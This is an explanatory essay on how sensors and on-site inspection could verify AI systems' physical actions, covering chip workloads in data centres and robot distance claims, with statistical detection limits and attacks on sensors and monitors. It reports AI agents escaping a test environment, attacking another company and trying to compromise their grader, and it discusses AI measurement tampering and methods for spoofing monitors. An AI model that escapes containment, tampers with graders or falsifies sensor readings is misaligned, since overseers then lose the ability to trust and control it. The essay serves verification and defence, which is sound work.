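# Verifying what AI systems do in the physical world with sensors and on-site monitoring

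## What it means to verify a physical action

Verification means finding out whether another party did what it says it did. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines it as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". Some of an AI system's actions are physical. Chips draw current and give off heat while they compute, a robot's arm moves through a room where people may be standing, and sensors can record both. Whether the recordings prove anything depends on the claim. For example, a company with a data centre might say that the chips in one hall only served users and trained nothing, while a company with a robot on a café floor might say that the robot never came within half a metre of a person.

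Claims of the first sort became pressing in 2026. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI developers, including his own company, Anthropic, to improve their models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined the call the same day, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. That month, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They have not agreed to slow anything down, but any such agreement would need a way for each side to check the other.

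### Chips, training and robot policies

Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images for video games, which requires many simple multiplications and additions at once. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic, so AI companies now buy GPUs by the hundred thousand and wire them together in data centres.

A trained AI model is physically a very large set of stored numbers called weights. During training, chips repeatedly run example data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference. During inference, the model answers a question without changing its weights. Serving users means running inference on questions from outsiders.

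AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, that companies could be required to spend all of their compute (computing capacity) on inference, which would rule out training. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* lists almost exactly the first claim among those that verification tools might make provable, though Amodo builds such tools and has an interest in that conclusion.

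The claim that a set of chips trained nothing is ambiguous, because much of modern training consists of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores the attempts before the weights change. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for tracking how AI companies use their chips, counts those attempts as internal inference and has a separate category for customer traffic that a company later uses to train its models. A hall of GPUs could therefore run only inference for a month while its output trained a model in another building. The claim would be true of those chips, but a treaty partner might still feel cheated. Before anyone installs a sensor, the parties have to settle whether the claim covers only weight updates on those chips or also inference whose output is used for training elsewhere.

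A robot's policy is the rule that turns its current sensor readings (camera images, joint angles) into the next command to its motors. Engineers used to write these rules by hand. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes newer robots controlled by neural networks trained on large amounts of data, often recordings of people demonstrating a task. A learned policy may have no line of code that sets a minimum distance from people, so an inspector who wants to know what distance the robot keeps has to watch it. The newer robots are also meant for homes and restaurants, where they are close to people all day, while older ones mostly worked in closed spaces where a factory could keep people out.

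### From action to verdict

Verifying a physical action involves four steps: a machine acts, the action leaves a physical trace, a sensor measures the trace, and someone judges the action from the reading. A physical trace is any measurable effect of the action, such as power draw, heat, sound, radio emission or motion. Each step can fail, and the failures differ between chips and robots.

The first action to verify is the arithmetic that chips perform hour after hour. Monitoring a set of chips can verify only what those chips do, and the arithmetic may happen elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues, in the context of research bans, that a check that works only on monitored chips cannot rule out research and training in a secret data centre.

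A computation leaves physical traces in the form of current in the supply cables, warm air, and data moving between machines, but different computations can leave much the same traces. Writing an answer for a paying customer and writing one to use later as training data may be the same operation on the same chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes the same point about two devices that engineers could add to existing hardware, tamper-detecting power meters and monitors of the traffic between chips. Both could authenticate their own measurements over time, but neither could verify what is happening inside the computation.

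Next, the meter turns the current into readings at a fixed rate. If it averages over a minute, a burst of a few seconds won't stand out. If the meter drifts, every reading is slightly wrong. The readings usually reach a person through a cable and a computer, where somebody could change them.

In the last step, a program or an inspector compares the readings with the declared workload, meaning the computation the company says its chips performed, and decides whether the two are consistent. Even with good readings, someone has to choose how large a mismatch counts as a violation. A stricter threshold misses fewer training runs but raises more false alarms, in which a compliant day of serving users gets flagged. Even a test that raises a false alarm in only one compliant hour out of a hundred would wrongly flag a compliant data centre about 88 times a year.

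In the robot example, the action is an arm swinging while somebody walks past. A claim that the robot stayed half a metre away has to specify which part of the robot the distance is measured from. If the robot is holding a tray, the relevant distance is from the edge of the tray, and someone has to decide that beforehand.

The traces that sensors can detect are light reflected from the robot's arm and the person, the noise of the motors, and the motion itself. A camera does not record a person hidden behind a shelf. Sensors in the robot's joints measure the arm's position quite precisely, but they do not measure where the person was.

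The readings come from camera frames, which miss any movement between them. At 30 frames a second, an arm moving at two metres a second travels nearly seven centimetres from one frame to the next. If the camera's estimate of distance is also accurate only to within five centimetres, a reading of 52 centimetres can't show whether the robot kept the required distance. To reach a verdict, software has to find the people and the robot in each image and compute the smallest distance between them across the whole day. It may overlook someone crouching to tie a shoe, or mistake a coat on a hook for a customer.

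The two claims use the words "only", "nothing" and "never". A single trustworthy reading can refute either claim, but confirming one takes a record without gaps, because a violation could happen during an hour missing from the power data or in a corner outside the camera's view. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), one of several proposals for monitoring data centres, proposes that the verifier record a fingerprint of all the traffic in and out, and that the company later show that its declared workloads account for that traffic. The scheme depends mainly on the record covering all the traffic. Real promises also take this form. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). To confirm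 that, an outsider would need grounds to believe that nobody anywhere in the company had used the model for that purpose during those two weeks.

### Who controls the readings

The operator is the party that owns or runs the monitored AI system, and the verifier is the party that checks the operator's claims. Technical papers often call the operator the prover. The verifier might be a regulator, an auditor, a rival company or another state.

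The easiest readings to get come from the machine itself. A GPU's software reports its power draw, and a robot logs its joint angles to a file. These readings are called telemetry. The monitored machine produces them, and they pass through hardware or software that the operator controls. An independent sensor sits outside the machine, and its readings reach the verifier without passing through the operator's hardware or software. For example, a verifier's own power meter, clamped around the cable that feeds a rack of GPUs, would be independent if it had its own data connection out of the building.

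Ambient monitoring observes the surroundings in which a system acts, for example with room cameras or a power meter for a whole site. Ambient monitoring is not necessarily independent. The café's security cameras are ambient, but if the footage sits on the robot company's server, the company can edit it, and the cameras are no more independent than the robot's own log. The verifier's clamp on one rack is independent but not ambient, because it measures only that rack.

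More detailed evidence tends to be less independent of the operator. Telemetry can identify the model that was running, the job and the person who started it, whereas a meter on the power cable measures only power draw. Even an honest operator has reasons to keep detailed readings private. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this a trade-off between transparency and security, because even basic facts such as a data centre's location or capacity can reveal other strategically valuable information.

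Verification also depends on whether the machine moves. Data centres are large and stay in one place. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of how states could check AI agreements, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that verifying rules on AI work in data centres looks possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They are much less optimistic about detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas, especially weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles. A café robot is far easier to verify than a military drone, but it also moves, and the verifier's camera can't follow it outside.

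### Logging, safety control and evaluation

Three related activities produce evidence or safety but do not amount to verification. The closest is logging, which leaves a record that nobody has checked. Dean and Larsen propose a scheme that separates logging from verification. A company would first log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and, depending on the kind of work, the model and the data. It would then sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In their worked example, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers. An outside auditor would examine the figures after they are published, and until then the 64% is only the company's claim. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their scheme would fail under the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would put on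 companies. They forecast that the extra auditing measures they propose could keep the error to about 6%.

Safety control stops or limits an action. Kojima and colleagues list the usual devices for robots: emergency stop buttons, limits on speed and torque, sensors that halt the arm on contact, and "virtual fences", software boundaries the robot may not cross. A working fence makes the half-metre claim true, but it gives no reason to believe the claim to an outsider, who would first have to know that the fence was on all day and that its software measured the distance correctly. A ceiling camera can show that the robot came too close but does nothing to prevent it. Some devices could do both jobs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board imagines future chips that attest to a property of a computation or even enforce it.

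Evaluation before deployment means testing a system in simulation or in a laboratory, sometimes with testers who try to make it fail. Even an excellent result is only a prediction of how the robot will probably behave, while the claim to be verified is about what one particular robot did on one particular floor. Kojima and colleagues point out that developers cannot eliminate accidents in advance, since people fail to notice a robot in a blind spot and hardware breaks without warning. For example, a camera mount can come loose months after the robot passed every test.

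### Three sources of error

A wrong verdict can come from a fault, a dishonest operator, or the AI system itself interfering with the sensors. A remedy for one may not address the others, so it helps to know which one to guard against.

The familiar sensor failures are unintentional faults, such as a fogged lens, a drifting meter or a loose connector. Calibration and a second sensor both help. If two cameras each miss one close approach in a hundred, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same one only once in ten thousand approaches. This calculation no longer holds if a dishonest operator runs both cameras' recordings through the same editing software, because the recordings can then agree without being accurate.

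The remedy for a dishonest operator is to take readings it does not control, using independent sensors, seals that show tampering, and site visits. Nuclear inspection is the usual model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency combines accounts of declared material with on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. The survey rates physical inspection of data centres as something governments could do now, but inspections take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Sensors would have to cover the time between visits, and that technology is less ready. The survey cites an earlier proposal whose highest level of audit includes continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. The proposers called that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

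Treating "the operator" as a single party is also a simplification. Dean and Larsen worry about executives who lie and about conspiracies inside a company that its leaders don't know about. They also worry about staff who put work in a convenient category without quite lying to anyone, which a seal on a meter does nothing to prevent.

The remaining source of error is measurement tampering by the AI system itself, which changes the readings without bringing about the outcome they are meant to show. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment that was meant to contain them, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight and Amodei both report that agents also tried to compromise the grader that was scoring them. The incident makes measurement tampering hard to dismiss as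 a hypothetical, although the grader was software and the incident is no evidence that an AI system can get at a power meter in a locked cabinet. The remedy is to leave the AI system no path to the sensor or to the computers that carry and store its readings. An honest operator will help with this, since the AI system would be deceiving it as well as the verifier. It can give the verifier access to the site, hand over its logs and let the verifier disconnect cables. The operator's telemetry still deserves no extra trust, because the AI system may have access to the machines that write it.

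## What honest sensors can and cannot tell apart

Even if nobody has compromised the sensors and their only inaccuracy is measurement error, the readings may not be enough to tell which of two activities a machine carried out.

Statisticians treat the verifier's problem as a test between two hypotheses, that the machine did the declared work or that it did something forbidden. Each hypothesis implies a probability distribution, which describes how often each possible reading would occur. The verifier has to decide which distribution the actual readings came from.

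A server might draw 1,000 W on average during its declared work and 1,050 W during forbidden work. If single readings scatter around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 W, about two-thirds of them fall within 100 W of that average. A reading of 1,080 W then fits the forbidden work slightly better, but declared work produces a reading at least that high about one time in five.

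### The smallest possible error

The total variation distance between the two distributions limits how well any test can tell them apart. It is the largest difference in the probability of any set of readings under the two hypotheses. For the server, the set with the largest difference is every reading above the midpoint, 1,025 W. Forbidden work produces such a reading about 60% of the time and declared work about 40%, so the distance is about 0.20. It would be 0 if the distributions were identical and 1 if no reading could come from both.

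Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, a textbook, prove that the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 1 minus this distance. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the smallest possible average error is therefore

½ × (1 − total variation distance).

The verifier reaches this minimum by choosing the hypothesis that makes the reading more probable. With one reading from the server, the average error is about 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

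The bound covers every method of analysis, including methods nobody has invented yet, so it can show that a sensor isn't worth installing. But it assumes that the verifier knows both distributions, which someone has to measure for real hardware. "Forbidden work" also covers many activities, and a test that easily detects a typical violation may do much worse on one whose readings are closer to normal. The verifier can therefore promise only what the test achieves on the violation whose readings are closest to normal.

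### What later analysis cannot recover

Readings usually go through several steps before anyone judges them. A meter rounds them, a program averages them, and a classifier turns them into a score. The data-processing inequality implies that no such step can make the two hypotheses easier to tell apart, because applying the same procedure to readings from both distributions cannot increase the distance between them. Processing the readings and then deciding is itself a test on the original readings, so its error cannot be lower than the smallest error possible for such tests.

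For example, the average of 100 independent readings from the server has a standard deviation of only 10 W, and a test on that average is wrong about 0.6% of the time. If the meter stored only whether each reading was above or below 1,025 W, a test on a single reading would be just as accurate, since the best test uses only that fact. But over 100 readings, the lowest achievable error would rise to about 2.2%, because 1,026 W and 1,300 W would count the same. No software could recover the lost accuracy from the stored record. Averaging the readings loses no information that the test needs when the scatter follows a bell curve.

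Keeping only totals of sensor readings can erase all the information that distinguishes two activities. Suppose two activities each keep the chips busy half the time and the network busy half the time, but in one the chips and the network take turns, while in the other they are busy at the same moments. A power meter and a traffic counter would give identical hourly totals for both. The original timestamped readings could distinguish the activities, but they can't be recovered from the totals. The parties therefore have to agree on what to store before monitoring starts.

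The inequality applies to analysis that uses only the readings. A second sensor or the company's job log can still help because it adds new evidence. Better software can help too, since a crude classifier may be much less accurate than the readings allow.

### How many readings are enough

A verifier that tolerates false alarms on 1% of compliant servers and wants a miss rate of one in a million needs about 200 independent readings. Averaging 200 readings reduces the standard deviation to about 7.1 W (100 W divided by the square root of 200). To flag only 1% of compliant servers, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above 1,000 W, or about 1,016 W. A server doing forbidden work goes undetected only if its average falls below that threshold, which is about 4.75 standard deviations below 1,050 W. This happens roughly once in a million tests.

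Halving the difference in power between the two activities quadruples the number of readings needed to tell them apart, and a difference of 5 W would require about 20,000. A meter that covers ten servers also needs more readings if only one of them breaks the rules, because the violation then changes the average power per server by a tenth as much.

A well-known shortcut gives about 110 readings, far fewer than 200. For each reading, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under declared work than under forbidden work. The average of these logarithms over declared work is the relative entropy, D, which measures how much evidence one reading contributes. For two bell curves of equal width, D is the squared difference between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is 50² / (2 × 100²) = 0.125. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, if the false-alarm rate stays fixed while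 the number of readings n grows, the smallest possible miss rate shrinks roughly like e^(−nD). Polyanskiy and Wu derive a "rule of thumb" for sample size from the lemma, which is to divide the natural logarithm of one million, about 13.8, by D. Here that is 13.8 / 0.125, or about 110.

With 110 readings, though, the server test misses about one violation in 570.

| Independent readings | Actual miss rate at 1% false alarms | Miss rate by the shortcut |
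|---|---|---|
| 25 | 43% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 11% | 0.19% |
| 110 | 0.18% | about 1 in a million |
| 200 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 70 billion |

The lemma is correct, but it describes the limit of very many readings. In that limit the threshold can be barely above 1,000 W, because the average of so many readings is very close to the true value. With 110 readings, the threshold has to be about 1,022 W to keep false alarms down to 1%. The shortcut leaves out this margin, which is nearly half of the 50 W gap.

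A refinement by the mathematician Volker Strassen restores it as a correction that grows with the square root of n. For the server at 200 readings, the shortcut gives −25 for the logarithm of the miss rate, and the correction adds about 16. The shortcut becomes more accurate as n grows, but slowly. For a miss rate of 10⁻⁴⁰, the target in Polyanskiy and Wu's example, it gives about 740 readings, but the server test would need about 980.

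The shortcut can be further off than in the server example. Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, considered 50 yes-or-no observations, with "yes" 60% of the time under one hypothesis and 25% under the other. The shortcut gives an error probability of one in a million. The true figure was 0.1% when they allowed the other kind of error 1.6% of the time, and 9.8% when they allowed it only 0.006% of the time. At the strictest setting, Strassen's correction also failed, giving an impossible probability of 84. The paper's own formula, which accounts for how small both errors have to be, gave 8.3%.

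*On the Exponential Approximation of Type II Error Probability of Distributed Test* (2019) calls the exponential approximation a useful proxy for the miss rate and claims that it becomes accurate without a large number of samples. The approximation is useful for comparing sensors, since a meter with twice the relative entropy needs about half the readings when the number of readings is large. But it shouldn't be used to decide how long an inspection lasts, because asymptotic results come with no concrete guarantee for a finite number of samples, as Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) point out in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*.

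The verifier can also take fewer readings by not fixing their number in advance. In a sequential test, the verifier updates the evidence after every reading and stops once it is strong enough either way. *Second-Order Asymptotics of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Li and Tan, 2020) starts from a classic result by Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz that, as such tests get longer on average, both error rates can shrink at the fastest rates that relative entropy allows. In a fixed-length test, making one error rate shrink faster makes the other shrink more slowly. For the server, Wald's standard approximations give an average of about 110 readings if the machine is compliant and about 40 if it isn't, with the same two error rates as before. The shortcut's figure is therefore about right for a sequential test, though a compliant server could by chance need well over 200 readings.

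### Noise and ambiguity

The scatter in the server's readings is noise. The two distributions overlap but differ, and Polyanskiy and Wu show that, given any difference, the error approaches zero as the number of independent readings grows.

More readings can't resolve ambiguity. If two activities give exactly the same distribution of readings, the total variation distance between them is 0 however many readings are taken, and the smallest average error stays at 50%. Answering customers and generating training data can be such a pair, in which case a more precise power meter wouldn't help tell them apart. How much ambiguity remains in real GPU power readings has to be measured.

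When one sensor can't distinguish two activities, a different kind of evidence is needed. Adding a thermometer to a power meter helps little, because nearly all the power a chip draws turns into heat, so two activities with the same power draw warm the air equally. The thermometer could still reveal that the meter has broken. A record of network traffic is more likely to distinguish the two activities, if they move different data.

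Besides noise and ambiguity, a verifier has to deal with error that all of a sensor's readings share. Suppose the server's meter has an unknown offset that stays the same all day, and that such offsets have a standard deviation of 20 W across meters. Averaging removes the scatter between readings but not the offset. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold then has to be about 1,047 W, and the test misses 43% of violations however long it runs. An unlimited record from this meter is only as informative as 25 independent readings. Calibrating the meter, or comparing the server's readings with those from a day when the verifier knows what the server was doing, would help far more than another month of data.

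Errors that fade over time are less harmful. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further reading, the verifier needs about 19 times as many readings, or 3,800 instead of 200. This limits the benefit of a faster meter. A thousand readings in one second may contain little more information than ten if the disturbance behind the scatter changes only every few seconds. Polyanskiy and Wu note that the Chernoff–Stein lemma extends to dependent data if the process is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics don't change over time and that one long record eventually shows everything typical of it. The long-run evidence per reading then replaces D. A permanent unknown offset breaks that condition, because even a long record from one meter doesn't show the offsets of other meters.

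### Blind spots, sampling and intent

A blind spot makes some violations impossible to detect from the footage. Suppose a perfect camera covers 90% of a café floor, and a robot comes too close to somebody once, at a random place. In one case out of ten, the footage looks the same as if nothing had happened. The total variation distance between footage with and without a violation therefore can't exceed 0.9, and the smallest possible average error with equal priors is 5%, even with flawless image analysis. If the robot came too close ten times at unrelated places, the chance that all ten were out of view would be one in ten billion. But if the only narrow passage is behind a shelf that blocks the camera, all ten could happen there, and the camera could miss them all despite covering 90% of the floor.

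Sampling leaves similar gaps in time. A meter that takes an instantaneous reading once a minute has a one in twenty chance of catching a three-second burst that starts at a random moment. Even the best test for a single burst then has an average error of at least 47.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. A meter that averages over the whole minute always includes the burst, but a 50 W rise lasting three seconds raises the average by only 2.5 W.

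Regular sampling can also make different signals look identical. If power rises and falls exactly once a second, a meter that reads it once a second always measures the same point in the cycle, so the record looks flat. A faster meter would show the cycle, but even a year of once-a-second readings wouldn't.

Some claims are about properties that no sensor registers. If a robot's arm hits a customer, the sensor recording is the same whether the robot misjudged the distance or aimed at the customer. Longer observation might distinguish the two, since a robot that aims at people would probably do it again, but a recording of one swing can't. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) say in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* that sensors usually can't detect or measure properties such as ethical or lawful behaviour.

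They also prove a limit on observation. In their model, a robot produces an endless stream of sensor inputs and responses, and it satisfies a property only if every stream it could ever produce does. A verifier may read the robot's program, choose its inputs and watch for a finite time before answering yes or no. For any property that some robots have and others lack, subject to mild technical conditions, no verifier answers correctly for every robot. The proof constructs a robot whose later behaviour depends on the verdict, and which violates the property after the verifier answers yes.

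The theorem covers everything a robot could ever do and assumes the robot can know when the verifier has stopped. But a complete recording can settle a claim about a finite stretch of the past, such as that a robot stayed at least half a metre from everyone last Tuesday. Verifiers can therefore check more by replacing claims about safe or lawful behaviour with claims about distance, speed or force. This loses some of the original meaning, because a robot can keep its distance from people and still block a fire exit.

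### When violators are rare

The analysis so far has assumed that both hypotheses were equally likely before anyone took a reading. In practice, most devices probably comply. Suppose 100,000 devices include 10 violators, and a test detects 99% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags about 10 violators and about 1,000 compliant devices, so only about one alert in a hundred identifies a real violation.

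Average error is a useless measure here because a verifier who declared every device compliant without looking would be wrong in only 0.01% of cases but would catch no violators. Better detection hardly helps, since a test that caught all 10 violators would still raise the same 1,000 false alerts. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. He found that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. For even half of the alerts among the 100,000 devices to be real, that rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

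If the errors are independent, the verifier can make false alerts rare without much more data. The server test with 200 readings had a 1% false-alarm rate and a one-in-a-million miss rate, but a large population with few violators needs the false-alarm rate to be the lower of the two. Raising the threshold from 1,016 W to about 1,034 W swaps the rates. Applied to 100,000 servers with 10 violators, the same 200 readings per server would then catch 9.9 violators on average and raise one false alert in every ten rounds of testing. In a large population, the common textbook assumption that a miss is much worse than a false alarm can lead the verifier to set the threshold too low, though the assumption may be right for a single suspicious machine.

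Retesting also works. If the verifier repeats the original 99%-and-1% test on the roughly 1,010 flagged devices, and the new errors are independent of the old ones, about 10 violators and 10 compliant devices remain. A third round leaves nearly all the violators and usually no compliant devices. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses a related proposal for computer networks, called waiting-time policies. These avoid both acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring every signal, which makes the detector pointless.

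Two different sensors can replace the second round, but the error rates depend on how the verifier combines their results. If the sensors' errors are independent, raising an alert only when both flag a device lowers detection from 99% to 98% and cuts false alerts from 1,000 to 10. Raising an alert when either sensor flags a device increases detection to 99.99% but doubles false alerts to about 2,000.

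When violators are rare, the number of readings a verifier needs also depends on whether forbidden or declared work produces the telltale signal. Suppose forbidden work produces a particular radio signal in 1% of readings and declared work never does. A single detection proves a violation, and about 230 readings per device are enough to cut the overall error to a tenth of what the verifier would get by declaring everyone compliant, however rare violators are. If instead declared work produces the signal in 1% of readings and forbidden work never does, the verifier has to infer a violation from the signal's absence. With one violator in 10,000, the same reduction then takes about 1,150 readings. Pensia and colleagues use a similar pair of distributions to show that the number of samples needed depends on which hypothesis is the rare one, which the asymptotic formula does not show.

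All these savings depend on errors that change from one test to the next. Suppose half of the 1,000 false alerts come from servers with worn fans that always draw an extra 50 W. A second test clears nearly all of the other 500 but flags the servers with worn fans again, as would every later test. About 500 compliant servers therefore stay on the list with the 10 violators. A second power meter wouldn't help, because the extra 50 W is real and both meters would measure it correctly. To clear those servers, the verifier needs a separate reading of the fans' power or someone to inspect them in person.

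## Sensors that have been compromised, and how to test them

The best-known case of falsified sensor readings is Stuxnet, malware designed to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) compared Stuxnet's code with the plant's design and found two separate attacks.

The older attack raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges, which strains their rotors. The malware recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor values, then replayed them in a loop until the attack ended. The operators' screens would have shown a plant running normally. The program meant to protect the centrifuges kept running, but it was reacting to the recording, and its commands no longer had any effect.

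The later attack, from 2009, raised the rotors' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. The malware suspended the program that updated the stored speed, so any display connected to that controller would have kept showing the value from before the attack. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen number would have looked right. Unlike the earlier attack, this one did not replay recorded values, according to Langner, although many accounts say it did.

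Langner argues, though, that experienced staff in the hall would have heard at least 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets. Listening would have been an independent check, because the sound didn't pass through the infected controllers. It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did. Nobody outside knows how many controllers it infected, and the problems at Natanz that inspectors reported from 2009 could have had other causes.

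The operator at Natanz was Stuxnet's victim. An operator that wants to deceive a verifier is in a stronger position than the attackers were, because it already owns the controllers.

### How many false sensors a verifier can tolerate

Suppose N noiseless sensors measure the same quantity and an adversary controls q of them, but the verifier doesn't know which. The verifier can recover the true value only if N > 2q. It can be sure of noticing a falsified reading only if N > q.

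Suppose five thermometers hang in a room where the temperature is 20 degrees. Two are corrupted and read 25, and the other three read 20. A verifier who knows that at most two are corrupted can conclude that 20 is correct, since 25 would require three false readings. If three might be corrupted, the verifier can't tell which value is correct, but still knows that at least one thermometer is wrong. The same is true if four are corrupted and read 25, because the fifth still reads 20. If all five are corrupted, they can all read 25, and the readings would show no sign of a problem.

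The verifier has to assume a value for q, because the readings can't establish it. If five thermometers agree, it's possible that none of them are corrupted or that all of them are.

Sensors are noisy, so even uncorrupted ones disagree, and a small false change to a reading can look like noise. Suppose five meters measure the server from the earlier example while it does forbidden work and draws 1,050 W on average. Each meter has independent scatter of 100 W, and two are corrupted. If the verifier averaged the five readings, a single corrupted meter could shift the result by any amount. The median, or middle value, is safer because two corrupted meters can't push it outside the range of the three uncorrupted readings. But if both report very low values, the median becomes the lowest uncorrupted reading, which is on average 85 W too low. The server then appears to draw about 965 W, which is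 below the 1,016 W threshold, so the forbidden work goes undetected. If each meter first averages 200 readings, the two corrupted meters lower the median by only about 6 W, to 1,044 W, and the verifier detects the work.

### Sensors that measure different things

Few machines have five copies of each sensor. Most machines instead have sensors for different quantities that are related by physics. A robot arm's position, for instance, follows from where it started and how fast it moved. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows when a verifier can use such relations to overcome false readings and recover a machine's true state, which is a list of numbers such as position and speed. The paper assumes that the verifier knows the equations by which the state changes, that the sensors are noiseless, and that an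 attacker can make q of them report anything.

The verifier can then recover the state only if each pair of possible starting states would produce different readings, at some point, on more than 2q sensors. As with the thermometers, if two starting states produced different readings on only 2q sensors, the attacker could falsify half of those sensors, and the readings would fit either state with q sensors corrupted.

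The number of corrupted sensors must therefore be below half the total, so at most two out of five. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all combinations of machine and sensors reach this maximum. "Almost all" means that if someone picked the numbers in the equations at random, the probability of getting an exception would be zero. But engineers don't pick them at random, and ordinary designs can be exceptions.

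An arm that slides along a rail might have two position sensors and three speed sensors. If it had started 10 cm further along and moved in the same way, only the position sensors would have given different readings. The verifier therefore can't tolerate even one corrupted sensor. If the position sensors disagree by 10 cm, the speed sensors can't show which one is right, and if both position sensors are corrupted in the same way, the verifier won't notice. For a claim that a robot stayed half a metre away from people, a third position sensor would help more than any number of extra speed sensors.

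Changing how the machine moves can also help. Fawzi and colleagues show that a local controller with access to uncorrupted readings can usually raise the number of false sensors the system can tolerate to the maximum. If such a controller pulls the arm towards a fixed point, an arm that starts 10 cm further away moves at a different speed, so the speed sensors also provide information about position.

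To find the true state, the verifier looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that could explain all the readings. With five sensors and at most two corrupted, it can try all ten pairs. With 100 sensors and up to 49 corrupted, there are about 10²⁹ sets of 49. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster approximation, but it may tolerate fewer corrupted sensors. They also assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout.

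### Attacks that no analysis of the readings can detect

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) calls an attack undetectable if the readings during it could also have come from normal operation. For the five thermometers, its theorems again give limits of two false readings that can be corrected and four that can be detected.

They also compare static monitors, which judge each set of simultaneous readings separately, with dynamic monitors, which also check whether the readings change over time as physics requires. If a water tank's measured level falls from three metres to one metre within a second, only a dynamic monitor would detect the problem, because both levels are possible but the tank can't drain that fast. In their model, a static monitor can't detect any attack that affects only the machine itself, because each state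 the machine passes through could also occur normally.

To get past a dynamic monitor, an attacker has to keep the readings consistent with the machine's physics at every moment. This is much harder, but it is possible on machines that have zero dynamics, meaning that certain interference changes the machine's state while its effects on the readings cancel out. Pasqualetti and colleagues simulated an attack that stole water from a reservoir in a supply network without the monitor detecting it.

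The assumed attacker knows the machine's equations and its exact state at all times, and has unlimited computing power. Few hackers come close to that, but an operator trying to deceive a verifier comes closer because it probably knows its own machine better than anyone else.

### Blinding a network of sensors

A verifier might instead install many cheap sensors that each report only "violation" or "no violation". *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) proves that an attacker who corrupts half of them can make the reports worthless. Suppose every sensor reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, but the corrupted ones report the opposite of their verdict. If half are corrupted, a randomly chosen sensor reports a violation half the time whether or not there is one (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5). The reports therefore give the verifier no reason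 to change what it believed beforehand.

If fewer than half of the sensors are corrupted, the verifier can still detect violations but needs more sensors. If 30% reverse their verdicts, a randomly chosen sensor reports a violation 66% of the time when there is one and 34% of the time when there isn't. In a large network, the verifier then needs about nine times as many sensors to be as accurate as it would be with none corrupted.

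In this model, a corrupted sensor has only its own observations to go on. It reaches a verdict with the same error rates as an honest sensor, then reports the opposite. Stefano Marano, Vincenzo Matta and Lang Tong had earlier studied a stronger attacker, who knows whether there is a violation and can succeed with fewer corrupted sensors. Let α be the share of sensors that are corrupted and TV the total variation distance between the distributions of an honest sensor's reports with and without a violation. The honest sensors contribute a difference of (1 − α) × TV between the two cases, and the corrupted ones can contribute an opposite difference of at most α. The two can cancel once α reaches TV / (1 + TV).

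More accurate sensors are harder to blind. For sensors that are right 90% of the time, TV is 0.8 and the threshold is about 44%. For single readings from the server's power meter, TV is only about 0.20, so corrupting one meter in six would be enough. If each meter averages 200 readings before it reports, TV is close to 1 and the threshold rises to almost half.

These thresholds assume that the verifier can't tell which sensors are corrupted. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to exclude any sensor whose reports deviate from the statistics expected of uncompromised ones. A sensor that reversed its verdict every day would soon stand out, but the reports of one that worked normally for a year and then reported falsely for an hour would look normal until that hour.

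### How much damage a hidden attack can do

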